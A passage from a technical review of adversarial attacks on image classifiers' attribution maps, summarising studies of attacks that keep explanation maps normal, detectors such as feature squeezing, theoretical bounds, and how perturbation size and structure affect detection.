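*Interpretability is a Kind of Safety* (2023) feeds attribution maps from several explanation methods to separate detectors and combines their verdicts with a random forest, a large set of decision trees. The paper argues that this prevents targeted attacks on the detector, because a random forest has no gradient for attackers to follow. But attackers can search by trial and error instead, as the black-box attacks on attribution maps do.

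### A wrong label with a normal map

All these detectors rely on the attacked image having an unusual map. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, showed that an attacker can change the label and keep the map normal. Their attack minimises

$$\ell(x+\delta,\, t) + \lambda\, \|h(x+\delta) - h(x)\|_2^2$$

where $\ell$ is the classification loss for the wrong label $t$. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs on two networks and four explanation methods: the gradient, CAM (the forerunner of Grad-CAM), MASK, which searches for the parts of an image that the prediction needs, and RTS, which trains a second network to produce the maps.

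The attack produced the chosen label for at least 96% of the images in every case. On ResNet-50, the CAM maps before and after the attack differed by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.22 for an ordinary attack. The difference fell from 0.22 to 0.01 for RTS, but only from 0.10 to 0.04 for the gradient. The ordinary attack had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255, and this attack used the same search procedure. Keeping the map close to the original therefore doesn't seem to require an unusually large perturbation.

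The X-ray experiments support the same conclusion. Perturbations that changed the prediction reduced the networks' AUC from 0.88 to 0.01, while the new maps had an average SSIM of at least 0.76 with the old ones. Zhang, Chao and colleagues also tested a commercial prototype on X-rays they had altered using their own networks. Its maps barely changed, but its AUC also fell by only 8.6%, so many of the perturbations may have had little effect on it. *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2023) reports a high success rate for a black-box attack of this kind against CAM.

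#### A detector that doesn't use the map

Zhang and colleagues tested their attack against feature squeezing, a detector that simplifies the image and checks whether the prediction changes. These are the detection rates on ResNet-50, with the result for MASK first and RTS second where there are two:

| How the detector simplifies the image | Ordinary attack | Attack that keeps the map normal | Same attack, adapted to the detector |
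|---|---|---|---|
| 4 levels per colour | 92.3% | 84.1% / 94.0% | 11.7% / 29.4% |
| 8 levels per colour | 72.7% | 89.2% / 88.3% | 35.9% / 13.9% |
| Blurring over 3 × 3 pixels | 97.3% | 98.6% / 99.0% | 16.5% / 3.4% |
| Averaging similar areas of the image | 52.3% | 74.7% / 75.3% | 51.7% / 29.4% |

The paper concludes that the new attack is about as detectable as the ordinary one. But in the second and fourth rows, the detector caught the new attack 16 to 23 percentage points more often, so keeping the map normal may leave extra traces. Adapting the attack to the detector removed most of this advantage and hardly affected the maps. The adaptation differed between blurring and colour reduction, so a detector that combines several simplifications might do better.

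The results don't include false-alarm rates, so even a 99% detection rate doesn't show how likely a flagged image is to be manipulated. If one image in 1,000 is manipulated, and a detector catches 99% of these but also flags 5% of the genuine images, about 50 of every 51 flagged images will be genuine.

#### Is there a limit to how normal the map can look?

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, argue that a change of label must leave traces if one looks at two maps, one for the original class $c$ and one for the new class $t$. Suppose the scores in each map add up to the class score, as they do for CAM (up to a constant factor) and for integrated gradients if the score at the baseline is zero. For any altered image $\tilde x$ with the label $t$,

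$$\tfrac12\Big(\|h^{(c)}(x) - h^{(c)}(\tilde x)\|_1 + \|h^{(t)}(x) - h^{(t)}(\tilde x)\|_1\Big) \;\ge\; \tfrac12\big(f_c(x) - f_t(x)\big)$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences. The first map must change by at least as much as the score for $c$ falls, and the second by at least as much as the score for $t$ rises. Together, these changes have to close the original gap between the two scores, however small or large the perturbation is.

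The bound doesn't guarantee a visible difference. Suppose the class scores are 12 and 4, and the attack brings both to 8, just enough to change the label. The maps must then change by 4 on average. If every value in the first map shrinks by a third and every value in the second doubles, they meet this requirement exactly. But most software rescales a map before displaying it, so both maps would look the same as before. Using the bound also requires the clean image's maps, which a detector doesn't have, and the bound doesn't apply to attacks that leave the prediction unchanged.

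#### Stable maps can help this attacker

Zhang and colleagues suggest two countermeasures: combining explanation methods that work in different ways, and training the explanation method on attacked images. They tried the second on RTS, training the network that produces its maps to give attacked images different maps from clean ones. The attack could then no longer produce normal-looking maps, and the maps of clean images stayed almost the same.

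No single requirement on the maps works against every attacker, because a requirement that stops one attacker can help another. Noppel describes this conflict through definitions of robustness, which differ in which inputs they compare and how similar the maps must be. One definition requires similar maps for all nearby inputs, while another requires this only for nearby inputs with the same label. The first rules out more manipulation, but it also helps an attacker who changes the label and wants the map to stay normal. A defender could instead require the map to change whenever the label does, which is the opposite of training for stable maps, but that would help an attacker who wants to change both.

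### Catching a false map behind a correct label

Noppel lists the detection of prediction-preserving attacks as an open question. Several signals might work in principle.

The attack by Dombrowski and colleagues barely changed the network's outputs. Even a much larger change in confidence is hard to recognise without the original image, because a confidence of 90% is not suspicious in itself. Feature squeezing doesn't need the original, because it compares the network's prediction on the image with its prediction on a simplified copy. But it looks for predictions that change when the image is simplified. If the manipulated image still gets the correct label with high confidence, its prediction may not change any more than the original's would, so feature squeezing could miss the manipulation.

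Some detectors look for known traces of attacks in the image or for unusual activations inside the network. Noppel expects these detectors to work about as well against attacks on explanations, unless they rely on explanation maps, because such attacks need at least as much perturbation as attacks on the prediction alone. Noppel did not measure this, and the argument is less convincing for attacks that leave the prediction unchanged. A detector trained on mislabelled images may have learned to recognise activations that belong to the wrong class, which these attacks need not produce.

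Software could flag an image if its plain and smoothed maps differ greatly, because smoothing restored the original maps of the images that Dombrowski and colleagues had manipulated. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) also applies smoothed explanations to manipulated images, in a test where the attack targets the plain map. But genuine maps can be just as unstable. In the max example, the plain gradient flips between two neighbouring inputs while the smoothed one stays near (0.5, 0.5). The plain and smoothed maps differ by the same amount at both inputs, so comparing them can't reveal which input an attacker has altered. An attacker who knows about this check can also target both maps at once.

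An attack on one explanation method often fails to manipulate the maps from others, so disagreement between methods can reveal it. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, perturbations designed for one method usually failed to keep the maps from other methods normal. However, perturbations designed for CAM changed the MASK and RTS maps 36% and 41% less than an ordinary attack did. Krishna and colleagues found that genuine maps also disagree, so a strict threshold for disagreement would cause many false alarms. Zhang, Chao and colleagues also warn that several methods can give consistent maps that are all unfaithful to the prediction. Noppel presents an attack that targets three methods at once, although it relies on a manipulated model.

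### Are larger or more structured changes easier to detect?

A stronger version of a fixed pattern is normally easier to see and measure. When the attacker can choose the pattern, however, a larger budget can make detection harder but not easier, because every perturbation that fits a small budget also fits a larger one, and the attacker can use the extra budget to evade the detector. Boopathy and colleagues observed something similar when they varied the budget of attacks that change the label. With a larger budget, the attacks could make the maps look more normal by most measures, though hardly by the sum over two classes.

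The feature-squeezing results also show that the budget alone does little to determine whether an attack is detected. The adapted attack against colour reduction had the same ℓ∞ limit as the basic one, but for RTS the detection rate with four levels per colour fell from 94% to 29%.

The structure of the changes also affects how easily they are detected. A sparse attack can leave visible dots by changing a pixel by a hundred steps while its neighbours stay the same. A filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood would remove most isolated dots, and software could then compare the explanation maps from before and after filtering. Zhou and colleagues note that sticker-like patches are often obvious because they don't match the rest of the image. The changes in their own altered mammograms were also structured, but they followed the anatomy, and radiologists missed between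 29% and 71% of these images.

None of these experiments measured how the size of the input change affects detection of attacks that preserve the prediction. Such a test would need attacks that distort the attribution map equally at several ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ0 sizes, and a detector that has a fixed false-alarm rate and is known to the attacker.
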